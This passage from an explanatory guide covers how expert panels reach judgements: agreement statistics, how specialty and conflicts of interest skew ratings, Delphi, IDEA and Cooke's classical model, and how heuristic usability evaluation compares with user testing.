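Suppose two panels each call 28% of situations inappropriate. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree about 60% of the time (0.28² + 0.72²). If they actually agree 80% of the time, kappa is (0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.5, or half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

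| What the panels identified | Agreement among the panels | Kappa for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Overuse of coronary revascularisation | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Underuse of coronary revascularisation | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Overuse of hysterectomy | 70–88% | 0.51 |

The heart panels agreed on overuse far more often than the hysterectomy panels, yet their kappas are almost the same. This can happen when one verdict is rare. If two panels each call 5% of situations inappropriate, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 95% gives a kappa of just 0.47.

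Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's standard to patients who had actually had the procedures. The proportion of cases judged inappropriate varied by 100%, meaning it could be twice as high under one panel's standard as under another's. The proportion judged necessary varied by only 20%. They concluded that such ratings may help to compare groups of patients, but that doctors should not rely on them alone when deciding how to treat an individual.

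People who judge alone agree much less. When the 48 journal editors assigned pitches to tiers, their agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.047). They agreed somewhat more on the rough order of the pitches, but drew the lines between tiers in different places. A direct comparison with the medical panels would be unfair, because each panel pooled the ratings of nine people who had read the same evidence and discussed it.

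Even perfect agreement between panels, a kappa of 1, would show only that their verdict is repeatable, since they could all share a bias. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria* (Shekelle, Chassin and Park, 1998) used a better test, comparing a panel's ratings with the results of later randomised trials. The experts had rated carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears an artery in the neck, before trials had tested it in many of the situations they considered. The later trials confirmed the ratings for 44 situations and refuted none. This is impressive, but those situations covered less than 30% of the operations surgeons performed in 1981, and the trials did not settle whether the panel was right about the rest.

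### How members' own work shifts the verdict

Changing the mix of professions on a panel changes its verdicts, and the most common pattern is that people favour what they do themselves. In Ayanian and colleagues' survey, cardiologists who performed invasive procedures rated angiography as more appropriate for uncomplicated cases than other cardiologists and primary care doctors did. Doctors at hospitals that offered heart surgery also gave it higher ratings than doctors elsewhere, while doctors who worked for health maintenance organisations, which provide care to members for a fixed fee, gave it lower ratings.

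Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments*, measured how surgeons' and cardiologists' ratings differed. Thirteen heart surgeons and cardiologists from five European countries rated two ways of treating narrowed heart arteries in 842 situations. For angioplasty, in which a cardiologist widens the artery with a balloon, the surgeons' ratings were between 0.64 and 1.22 points lower than the cardiologists', depending on the patient's condition. For bypass surgery, the surgeons' own procedure, their ratings were 0.59 to 0.69 points higher.

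Gaps of that size can change a verdict. Suppose a panel of nine has seven cardiologists and two surgeons. If the organisers reversed those numbers and each specialty's ratings stayed the same, the average rating for angioplasty would fall by up to 0.68 points (5/9 of 1.22), enough to turn a borderline "appropriate" into "uncertain". Nationality mattered less. The Spanish members rated angioplasty above the average for three of four conditions, but they did not do so for bypass surgery, and members from the other countries showed no clear pattern. With 13 people from five countries, one or two individuals could create or hide a national difference.

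Members of other panels also favoured treatments from their own field. *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared how nine chiropractors and a mixed panel of nine chiropractors and medical doctors rated spinal manipulation for low back pain. Both panels called it inappropriate more often than appropriate, but the chiropractors called it appropriate more often than the mixed panel did. In the experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, with 346 participants in 20 groups, profession made a larger difference than age or sex. Mental health specialists rated cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue about 1.2 points higher on a nine-point scale than family doctors did.

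The mix of experts on a panel matters most in doubtful cases. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) reports that a panel of eye specialists called surgery inappropriate in 0.4% of 2,894 hypothetical situations, while two mixed panels did so in about 7%. But when the researchers applied the ratings to about a thousand real operations, the eye specialists and the mixed panel that had met in person each approved 92%. Few of the real patients were in the situations on which the panels disagreed. Almost any competent panel may thus reach the same verdict on a product that is plainly good or plainly bad, but the developer can't know beforehand that the product is such a clear case.

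People who perform a procedure may favour it because they have seen it work, because they earn money from it, or because they trained in it after deciding it was worthwhile. The ratings alone can't separate these explanations, so it would be wrong to treat the practitioners' higher scores simply as bias. The same problem arises with programmers who use an AI assistant every day. They know its strengths and faults best, but a panel of them would leave out the programmers who stopped using it because they found it useless.

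Bernstein and colleagues recommend panels from several specialties, because their members' views differ more. That is sensible if the organisers report each group's ratings separately. If they publish only the average, the result depends partly on how many seats each group had, and readers cannot see the disagreement the mixed panel was meant to reveal.

### When organisers can leave users out

Mixed panels often include several professions but none of the people the decision affects. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) deliberately left patients out of the panel for *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*. Synthetic data are artificial records generated by a computer model trained on real ones, which let researchers share hospital data, for example, without sharing anyone's actual record. Such data can still leak private details, and the panel of 13 experts sought to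 agree on how to measure the leak. The organisers explained that they wanted a technical evaluation of existing measures, so they invited neither patient representatives nor members of ethics committees.

This was reasonable for much of the work. One of the panel's 11 recommendations concerns the F1 score, which researchers use to measure how well an attacker could tell whose records went into the training data. The score depends on how common those people are in the group the attacker considers, so the panel recommended reporting it relative to what an attacker could achieve by guessing. This recommendation rests on mathematics, so patients' opinions could not change it.

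Other recommendations involve a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. One proposed 0.2 as the reference point for this relative score. After three rounds of rating, the experts were still "uncertain" about it, and it was the only one of the 11 recommendations they did not endorse. People who know how to measure a leak do not necessarily know how large a leak patients should tolerate in return for better research. The panel did endorse a rule on when to call another kind of disclosure risk "unacceptably high". The absence of patients is harder to defend there, because their information would leak. The experts agreed that whether to penalise accurate guesses about people whose records were never in the data "requires a broader ethical framework", and it was sensible for a technical panel to leave that question open.

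Organisers can defend leaving users out when the answer does not depend on what users experience or value. For example, a pharmacist can check a dose without asking patients. But patients have at least as good a claim as pharmacists to be heard on whether one wrong dose in ten thousand letters is acceptable if more people understand the letters.

Coulter and colleagues warn that patients on such panels may feel intimidated or lost among scientists and clinicians. They suggest training, anonymous ratings, and equal numbers of patients, scientists and clinicians, or even twice as many patients as either of the other groups. They also suggest panels made up only of patients. These measures help patients raise concerns that the specialists have missed, but three or even nine patients cannot show how many others share them.

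### Personal networks and conflicts of interest

Most organisers find experts through people they know. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026) observe in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* that medical panels are rarely selected at random and that members with similar training and surroundings can produce an artificial consensus.

Public criteria reduce the organisers' discretion. Pilgram and colleagues began with people who had served on the editorial board of a privacy journal and the committee of a privacy conference, which gave them 11 names. Those experts and the organisers nominated nine more, and 13 of the 20 accepted. Anyone can check such criteria, although people who sit on the same boards and committees may well share assumptions.

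*A Latin American, Portuguese and Spanish consensus on a core communication curriculum* defends choosing experts by nomination. The organisers used snowball sampling, in which experts name further experts, and chose 51 people from eight countries out of 104 candidates. They argue that this reaches more widely than picking members directly and reduces the influence of their own preferences, but they concede that other people might have reached a different consensus. Nomination does reduce the organisers' influence, but experts tend to nominate people they regard highly, and in the Australian and New Zealand workshops high regard was a poor guide to accuracy.

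Financial ties to manufacturers are a more familiar concern. *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies of whether experts with such ties recommend drugs and devices more often. The review's journal version, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, drew on 21 studies and found that favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as likely where ties existed, with a plausible range of 1.09 to 1.44. If 50 in 100 documents without ties favoured a product, about 63 in 100 with ties would do so. Nejstgaard and colleagues caution that other differences between the documents may explain part of this. For example, a company might hire experts who already liked its drug. The review could not determine whether non-financial conflicts, such as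 having built a career on one treatment, affect recommendations.

Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest can leave a panel short of knowledge, especially when a technology is so new that most people who understand it helped to build it. *Update of the evidence- and consensus-based S3 guideline on atopic dermatitis*, a German guideline on eczema from 2026, restricts votes instead. Its organisers classed up to €1,500 a year for sponsored lectures or writing as a low conflict, larger sums or any paid advisory work as moderate, and share ownership as high. For all but one chapter, they counted only the votes of experts with low conflicts or none. Such a rule lets organisers draw on an expert's knowledge without counting their vote, though a well-paid expert may still persuade colleagues during the discussion. Similarly, a developer can explain to a panel how a product works and leave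 the others to judge it.

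## How judgements are asked for and combined

A panel's answer depends on how the organisers ask the question and combine the members' answers, as well as on who the members are. Suppose the company with the app for hospital letters adds a doctor to its panel of an interface designer, a pharmacist and a ward nurse. It asks the four to predict how many more patients out of 100 will take their medicines correctly a month after leaving hospital if they have the app. The doctor privately thinks 2, the nurse 3, the designer 6 and the pharmacist 10. In the invented trial, the true answer was 3.

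### Discussion, Delphi and IDEA

The simplest procedure is an open discussion. The pharmacist, the most senior member, speaks first and says 10. The designer raises her answer from 6 to 8, the nurse doesn't like to contradict him, and the doctor is in a hurry, so the group reports "8 to 10", although their private answers averaged about 5. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn that group discussion brings dominating personalities and halo effects, in which people trust someone's judgement on one matter because that person impresses them in another. A meeting lets people ask each other what they mean, but it has no step that protects a quiet member's opinion.

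Delphi removes the influence of rank and of the first speaker. The organiser sends all the members the same questionnaire, which they answer alone. The organiser then sends back the median answer, here 4.5, with the members' reasons but not their names. The nurse has written that many of her patients are over eighty and don't use apps. The pharmacist had not thought of this and lowers his answer to 7 in the second round. After two or three rounds, the organiser reports the final median.

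The feedback is meant to spread knowledge that only one member had. But some members may move towards the median simply because it is the median, which increases agreement without adding knowledge. A questionnaire can also leave a misunderstanding uncorrected. For example, the pharmacist may have been thinking only of patients who open the app, while the others were thinking of everyone who leaves the hospital.

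Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts give private estimates before and after a discussion. They first look into the problem on their own and give an estimate, so the first speaker can't influence them. A facilitator then shows them all the estimates and leads a discussion, where a pharmacist might learn, for example, that the question covers every patient. Everyone then gives a second, anonymous estimate, so a nurse who said nothing in the meeting can still disagree with the pharmacist. The facilitator combines the second estimates by calculation, so the group can produce an answer without reaching agreement.

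IDEA also changes the form of the question. Experts give a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and their confidence in the range, as in the Australian and New Zealand workshops on expert status. Asking for the two extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence by making experts think about how they could be wrong.

IDEA is fairly cheap. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) recommends it partly because conservation projects can rarely afford face-to-face sessions or a trained facilitator. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a trial conducted entirely remotely, in which 76 participants in eight groups made estimates about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef.

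### Cooke's classical model

Delphi gives every member an equal say, and IDEA usually does too. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. People have used it to assess nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

Each expert gives three numbers for every quantity. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second, and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. This leaves a 90% chance that it lies between the first and third. The width of that range shows how certain the expert is, so a confident 10 and a hesitant 10 are not treated as the same answer, as they often are with single guesses.

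The experts also answer calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. The organisers use these to detect overconfidence and to judge accuracy without relying on reputation, which is a poor guide. Hanea and Nane prefer questions from the same field whose answers are not yet public. For example, experts who meet in November could estimate vaccination rates that an official report will publish in December. The company with the app could use unpublished results from trials of other patient leaflets. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 such questions, although many panels have used about ten.

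The first score, statistical accuracy, compares how often the true values fell into each part of an expert's distribution with how often they should have. The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities *p* of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If *s* is the share of true values that actually fell into each interval and *M* is the number of questions, the organisers calculate

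2*M* × the sum over the four intervals of *s* ln(*s*/*p*).

The mismatch is zero when the shares equal the probabilities and grows as they diverge. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. The organisers read it from a standard statistical distribution (chi-square with three degrees of freedom). A score near 1 is good, and a score below 0.05 suggests that the expert's probabilities are wrong.

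The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. For each question, the organisers take a span that covers all the experts' answers and the true value, plus 10% on either side. For percentages, they use 0 to 100. If *r* is the fraction of the span that each interval occupies, informativeness is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the intervals, averaged over the questions. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole span scores zero.

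Suppose the nurse and the pharmacist each answer ten calibration questions about percentages. The nurse typically gives a wide range, such as 30, 50 and 70, while the pharmacist typically gives a narrower one, such as 40, 50 and 60.

| | Nurse | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Informativeness | 0.55 | 1.1 |
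| Product of the two scores | 0.46 | 0.002 |
| Weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The pharmacist's ranges are half as wide, but they contained the true value only four times out of ten, when they should have contained it about nine times. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of two scores, statistical accuracy and informativeness. Accuracy can vary a thousandfold between experts, while informativeness rarely varies more than a few-fold, so differences in weight come mostly from accuracy.

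The organisers then apply the weights to the experts' answers to the question they care about. If the nurse's three numbers for the app's effect are 0, 3 and 10 and the pharmacist's are 8, 10 and 12, the weighted combination is almost identical to the nurse's distribution, with a median of about 3, whereas the plain average of their two middle values is 6.5.

In the full version of the model, experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers try different cut-offs and keep the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the calibration questions. This is called optimising the weights, and it often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

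With ten questions the scores are unstable. If one more true value had fallen below the nurse's lowest number (2, 3, 4, 1 instead of 1, 4, 4, 1), her statistical accuracy would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. Hanea and Nane caution against reading much into differences between experts who score well. But the formula gives an expert who scores 0.4 half the weight of an equally informative one who scores 0.8.

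The score is better at detecting bad calibration, which is common. Hanea and Nane report that about 73% of more than 300 experts in earlier professional panels scored below 0.05. Combined distributions scored that low only 6.7% of the time, partly because combining experts who disagree produces wider ranges. This comparison makes the weighted combinations look better than they should, because their weights came from the same questions used to score them.

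### Why more experts stop helping

Averaging reduces error because one expert's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. It works less well if they tend to miss in the same direction. Suppose each expert's error has variance *σ*² and the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. The sum of *n* errors then has variance *nσ*² from the individual experts plus *n*(*n* − 1)*rσ*² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

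*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

With *r* = 0 this is *σ*²/*n*, the formula for independent experts. With *r* = 0.4, the average of twenty experts' judgements has a variance of 0.43*σ*², about the same as the average from 2.3 independent experts. A panel of four is already equivalent to 1.8 independent experts. The variance stays above 0.4*σ*² however many experts the company adds, so a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent experts.

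A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed 40 panels with 698 experts and 586 quantities whose true values were known. For each expert and quantity, he recorded where in the expert's distribution the true value fell, for example at the 80th percentile. The average correlation between experts on the same panel was 0.39. These are correlations between percentiles, not raw errors, so the formula applies only roughly.

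Three experts whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 are worth 2.5 independent ones, which is the upper limit for a panel of any size when the correlation is 0.4. The company would therefore gain more from adding a nurse in another town, or a doctor who has read different studies, than from adding ten more pharmacists from the same hospital. The formula also supports collecting private estimates first. In the open discussion, the designer moved from 6 to 8 because the pharmacist had said 10, so her error then partly repeated his.

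Experts with correlated errors tend to guess too high together on one question and too low together on another, whereas a common bias shifts all their guesses in the same direction every time. Averaging does not reduce a common bias at all. The experts in the earlier example guessed 7 points too high on average. If their errors around that bias also have a correlation of 0.4, the typical error rises from 7.6 to 8.3 points for a panel of four and from 7.1 to 8.0 for a panel of 36. Calibration questions can reveal a common bias, because experts who overestimate eight effects out of ten will probably overestimate the next.

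Agreement within a panel doesn't show whether its members share a bias. Cooke examined whether experts were more accurate if their 90% ranges tended to contain or miss the true value on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges. Experts who agreed more with the others scored better in panels that were accurate overall, but worse in inaccurate panels. Across all 40 panels, these patterns cancelled out, and the average rank correlation was −0.08. An organiser who doesn't already know that a panel is accurate therefore learns almost nothing from its members' agreement.

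### Averaging best guesses or whole distributions

Organisers who have each expert's three numbers can average either the numbers or the probabilities they represent. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) shows the difference with two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which is just as narrow but contains no value that either expert thought likely. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution spread between 0 and 11, which shows that the experts disagree.

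The choice also affects the best single forecast. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella. The true number was 200, and the average of the experts' medians was 533. The median of the combined distribution was close to 200, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance. One expert who guesses 10,000 adds about 200 to the average of 48 medians but barely moves the median of the combined distribution.

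Cooke's 2025 paper compares three ways of combining judgements, using 49 panels with 530 experts. The average error was 1,472 for averaged medians, 3.8 for distributions combined with equal weights, and 2.2 for distributions combined with performance weights. Cooke calls these percentage errors, but they are the size of the error divided by the true value, so 1,472 means that forecasts missed by an average of 1,472 times the true value.

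Tiny true values inflate the first figure. If the truth is 0.001 and the forecast is 1, the error is 999 times the true value, even though both numbers may be negligible in practice. Cooke and colleagues' table of such errors covers 569 forecasts, and one miss of about 840,000 times the true value would produce an average of 1,472 even if the other 568 forecasts were perfect. The same instability affects Cooke's finding that larger panels tended to have slightly larger percentage errors, so that finding is weak evidence against large panels.

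Cooke and colleagues also used a geometric mean of error ratios, which a few extreme cases can't dominate. By that measure, averaging experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. The paper describes these as error reductions of 46% and 65%, but a fall from 1.46 to 1 is a reduction of 32%, and a fall from 1.65 to 1 is 39%. Most of the gain comes from combining distributions instead of averaging medians, and this needs no calibration questions. Performance weights reduce the remaining error by only about 12%, and Cooke and colleagues used the same questions to set the weights and measure the errors.

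### The dispute over performance weights

A fair test of performance weights uses questions that played no part in setting them. Organisers rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about, so researchers set the weights on some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. Clemen (2008) raised this issue in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, where he left out one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 panels, a result at least that good being expected by chance about one time in five if the two methods were equally good.

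In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) divided the questions of 13 panels in half and used each half to set weights for the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons, which would happen by chance about once in 800 times if the comparisons were independent. But each panel supplied two comparisons with the same experts. Counted by panel, performance weights won both halves in nine, lost both in two, and won one half in the other two. Excluding the two split panels, the probability of doing that well by chance is about 3%, which is still evidence in favour of performance weights, but much weaker.

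Cooke also argued that Clemen's method is biased against performance weights. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) explains the bias using a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another puts it at 20%. They have done equally well, so they get equal weights and their combined forecast is 50%. If a researcher leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails. The first expert then gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. When the researcher tests this forecast on the missing tail, it gives tails only a 32% chance. The same happens in reverse when a head is left out, so the weighted combination does worse than equal weights on every omitted toss.

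This objection is sound and weakens both Clemen's result and a later null result by Lin and Cheng, who used the same method on 40 panels. Other researchers tried many ways of dividing the questions. Eggstaff and colleagues found that performance weights did better in 45 of 62 panels. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that they did better in 26 of 33 newer panels. When Cooke and colleagues enlarged that newer set to 49 panels, the weights did better in 42.

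In those last two studies, "ahead" means a higher product of statistical accuracy and informativeness, the same score that Cooke's model uses. Performance weights scored higher because their ranges were narrower. Their average statistical accuracy on new questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy small, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. They may be right, but when there were ten calibration questions, each test used only two, and two questions can hardly show that a forecast is overconfident. A developer who wants the best estimate may accept the lower accuracy, but one who fears an unlikely harm might prefer the wider ranges.

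Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts really differ or some were just lucky. They randomly shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 panels, the experts' average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. By luck alone, this would happen in only two or three panels. Some experts therefore seem consistently better than others, at least within one questionnaire. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

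Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, doubted that calibration questions can identify the better experts. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), they argued that ten questions are too few to establish whether someone is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, objected that they had ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform. Both sides have a point, because ten questions are too few to rank two decent experts but enough to identify one whose 90% ranges miss the true value six times out of ten.

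The newest criticism is that even the ten calibration questions may carry less information than ten independent ones. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that the model treats the questions as independent, although they often share a cause. In one panel, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in the same year, so an expert who failed to foresee a worldwide surge would miss most of them through one mistake. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 questions in each of three such panels carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimates depend heavily on how he models the shared causes. Among 453 experts in 45 published panels, 75% scored below 0.05 on statistical accuracy. If their questions had carried half as much information as the model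 assumes, the figure would have been 53%.

Shared causes of error might also explain part of the shuffling result. One mistake that spoils eight of an expert's answers makes that expert look consistently bad, and shuffling spreads those answers among the other experts.

Calleo then simulated panels of eight experts whose true quality he knew. Optimised weights were concentrated almost entirely on one or two experts and did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. Weights without the cut-off, which kept all eight experts in, had forecast errors 13% to 19% smaller than equal weights did. Surprisingly, correcting the scores for shared causes did not improve the forecasts. The simulation suggests that weighting can help, but that most of the benefit is lost when one or two experts get nearly all the weight.

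Evidence from outside Cooke's collection of panels is mixed. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compared equal weights with performance weights for forecasts of Covid-19 in the United States. The two did about equally well for cases. For deaths, performance weights made the combined human forecasts worse under one way of filling in missing answers and better under another. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), which concerns surveys of inflation forecasters, uses equal weights as its benchmark because they are hard to beat in practice.

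Weighting looks better when forecasters have long records or differ greatly in quality. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a tournament in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events. Prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes, were more accurate than the simple average of forecasts that others submitted directly. Team forecasts were more accurate than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the resulting probabilities for miscalibration. They made all three changes together, so the improvement can't be attributed to weighting alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models and found that equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but fragile when some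 were unreliable.

A panel of four people with a handful of test questions therefore has little reason to use performance weights. Equal weights are the sensible default unless one member's ranges are plainly far too narrow.

### The least a small team can do

A team with no budget for a full elicitation can still improve an informal panel in an afternoon, starting with the wording of its questions. In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, the zoologist William Sutherland gives the example of asking how many diseased animals are in an area. Some experts will count animals that have recovered and others won't. Similarly, the company with the app has to specify which patients it means, what counts as taking a medicine correctly, and what the comparison group receives. Trying the question on one outsider first will catch most of the ambiguity.

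Before anyone speaks, each expert should write down a low value, a high value, a best guess and a reason. This takes about ten minutes, and it means that a nurse whose best guess is 3 records it before she hears a pharmacist say 10. Someone without a stake in the product can then read out the answers without names and ask the panel to explain the largest differences. After the discussion, everyone answers again in private.

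The team should decide how to combine the answers before seeing them, so that it can't choose the method that favours its product. The median of the best guesses is simple, and one extreme answer has little effect on it. To capture uncertainty as well, the team can ask each expert to divide 100 points among ranges such as "below 0", "0 to 5", "5 to 10" and "above 10", then average the points in each range. This equally weighted combination of distributions needs only a spreadsheet with one row per expert. The team should keep the separate rows, because an average of 25 points in every range could come from four experts who are all unsure or from four who are each certain of a different range.

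Finally, the team can ask the experts for 90% ranges on about five questions about unrelated past products whose results it can look up. A well-calibrated expert would miss three or more of the five less than 1% of the time. Five questions are too few to weight the experts' judgements, but if most of the panel misses three or more, the team should treat the ranges for its own product as much too narrow.

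## Panels that look for faults in a design

A panel that looks for faults lists what its members find instead of averaging their judgements. One member can therefore add a fault that everyone else overlooked. A member can just as easily add something that isn't a fault, because the others don't vote on the list.

### How a heuristic evaluation works

The best-known method of this kind is heuristic evaluation, which Nielsen and Molich presented in 1990. The heuristics are a short list of principles, originally nine and now usually ten. Under these principles, a design should, for example, show users what the system is doing, use words they know, and give error messages that explain how to fix the problem.

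Each evaluator first inspects the interface alone and writes down every feature that breaks a principle and why it could cause trouble. Working alone keeps them from copying one another. Someone then merges the lists so that a fault several people described differently appears only once. Finally, the evaluators rate how severe each fault is. The usual scale, as given in *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025), runs from 0 (not a problem) through cosmetic, minor and major problems to 4 (a catastrophe that developers must fix before release).

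In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) asked evaluators to inspect a printed dialogue from a telephone banking system. To move $1,000 between two accounts, a customer keys in the account details, enters the amount in cents as 100000 and confirms the transfer. The system then responds that the customer does "not have access to use this function". This message comes only after the customer has done all the work, and it doesn't identify the function or explain how to get access. Asking for cents breaks the principle of speaking the user's language, because few people think of $1,000 as 100,000 cents.

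### How many evaluators a panel needs

A single evaluator misses many of a design's faults. Nielsen listed 16 faults in the banking dialogue. On average, a computer science student with no usability training found 22% of them, a usability specialist found 41%, and a usability specialist who also knew telephone systems found 60%. PeteChat's panel had only one interface expert.

Groups do better because their members miss different faults. Nielsen and Thomas Landauer proposed a formula for how much better:

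found = *N*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)

Here *N* is the number of faults in the design, *p* is the chance that one evaluator finds a given fault, and *k* is the number of evaluators. Each evaluator misses a fault with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 0.31, five evaluators all miss a given fault about 16% of the time, so together they find about 84% of the faults. Five more evaluators would raise this only to 98%, which is why usability textbooks often recommend a panel of three to five.

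The formula assumes that evaluators work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. In Nielsen's data, some faults were much harder to find than others. Of the untrained students, 68% noticed that the error message came too late, but none noticed that the system switched between "press" and "enter". Extra students found the same easy faults and missed the same hard ones. With an average *p* of 0.22, the formula predicts that five students will find 71% of the faults, but groups of five found only 51%. Applying the formula to each fault separately, with its own *p*, gives 49%, close to the actual result. Using an average *p* therefore overstates how many faults a panel will find.

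The formula also treats *N* as known and every listed fault as real. Nielsen compiled the 16 faults from his own inspection and the evaluators' lists, without watching any bank customers. A fault that nobody spotted is missing from the total, so the evaluators may have found a smaller share of the faults than the percentages suggest.

Five evaluators may be enough to find most faults, but measuring an effect usually takes dozens or hundreds of people per group. Gray and Salzman (1998) point out in *Damaged Merchandise?* that even the advice to use a handful of evaluators came from experiments with many more people, such as Nielsen's, which had 64.

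### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is a problem that experts report and users have, a miss is one that users have but experts do not report, and a false alarm is one that experts report but users do not have. Suppose three inspectors give the company with the hospital app a merged list of 24 faults. The company then watches patients use the app and sees 20 problems, 12 of which are on the list. The inspectors have 12 hits, 8 misses and 12 false alarms. Their recall, the share of users' problems that they found, is 60% (12 of 20). Their precision, the share of their reports that were right, is 50% (12 of 24). Listing more faults could have raised their recall and lowered their precision, so the length of a panel's list is a poor guide to its quality.

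Catani and Biers (1998), Stanton and Stevenage (1998), and Rooden and colleagues (1999) compared the problems evaluators predicted with those users actually had. Across the three studies combined, 36% of all the problems that evaluators predicted or users had were hits, 21% were misses and 43% were false alarms. So 54% of the evaluators' predictions were false alarms, and the evaluators missed 37% of the users' problems.

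The three studies had similar results, although the products had little in common. But Rooden and colleagues studied a coffeemaker, and Stanton and Stevenage studied people who were learning to predict errors, so experienced specialists who inspect software might do better.

Some reports counted as false alarms are real faults that the user test did not reveal. If a fault troubles one user in ten, a test with five users will miss it 59% of the time. A company that drops every report its five users did not confirm will therefore leave some real faults in the product. The risk is small for common faults, since a five-user test would miss a fault that troubles half of all users only 3% of the time.

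### Expert reviews against user tests

The best-known result in favour of experts comes from the computer company Hewlett-Packard. *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991) compared four ways of evaluating a visual interface for the UNIX operating system before its release. Four interface specialists inspected the interface over two weeks, and a professional tester watched six PC users learn and use it. One team of three software engineers checked it against design guidelines, and another worked through typical tasks step by step. Seven raters then scored the severity of each reported fault.

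| | Specialists | User test | Guidelines | Task walkthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults reported | 105 | 31 | 35 | 35 |
| In the most severe third | 28 | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| In the least severe third | 52 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Hours of analysis | 20 | 199 | 17 | 27 |

The specialists found the most serious faults with very little work, even counting the 15 hours they spent learning the program. No specialist found more than 42 faults alone, so the result depended on having several specialists. Half of the faults they listed were trivial, whereas the user test found almost no trivial ones.

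Gray and Salzman reviewed this experiment and four other influential comparisons, and concluded that weak designs undermined much of what people believed about these methods. At Hewlett-Packard the groups had only three to six people, and the researchers compared the groups' totals without allowing for differences between individuals, so one exceptional specialist could account for much of the lead. Two of the engineers who applied the guidelines had already used the program for 20 and 40 hours. The severity raters could recognise reports from the user test by phrases such as "users had trouble", which may have made those faults seem more serious.

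Gray and Salzman's most damaging criticism is that Jeffries and colleagues removed duplicates within each group but not between groups, so a fault that all four groups found counts four times in the total of 206. As a result, the figures don't show how many of the specialists' 105 faults troubled the six users. The experiment measured how many faults each group reported and how much effort it took to find them, but not how many were real problems for users. Gray and Salzman thought it would have made a useful case study of the choices facing one company.

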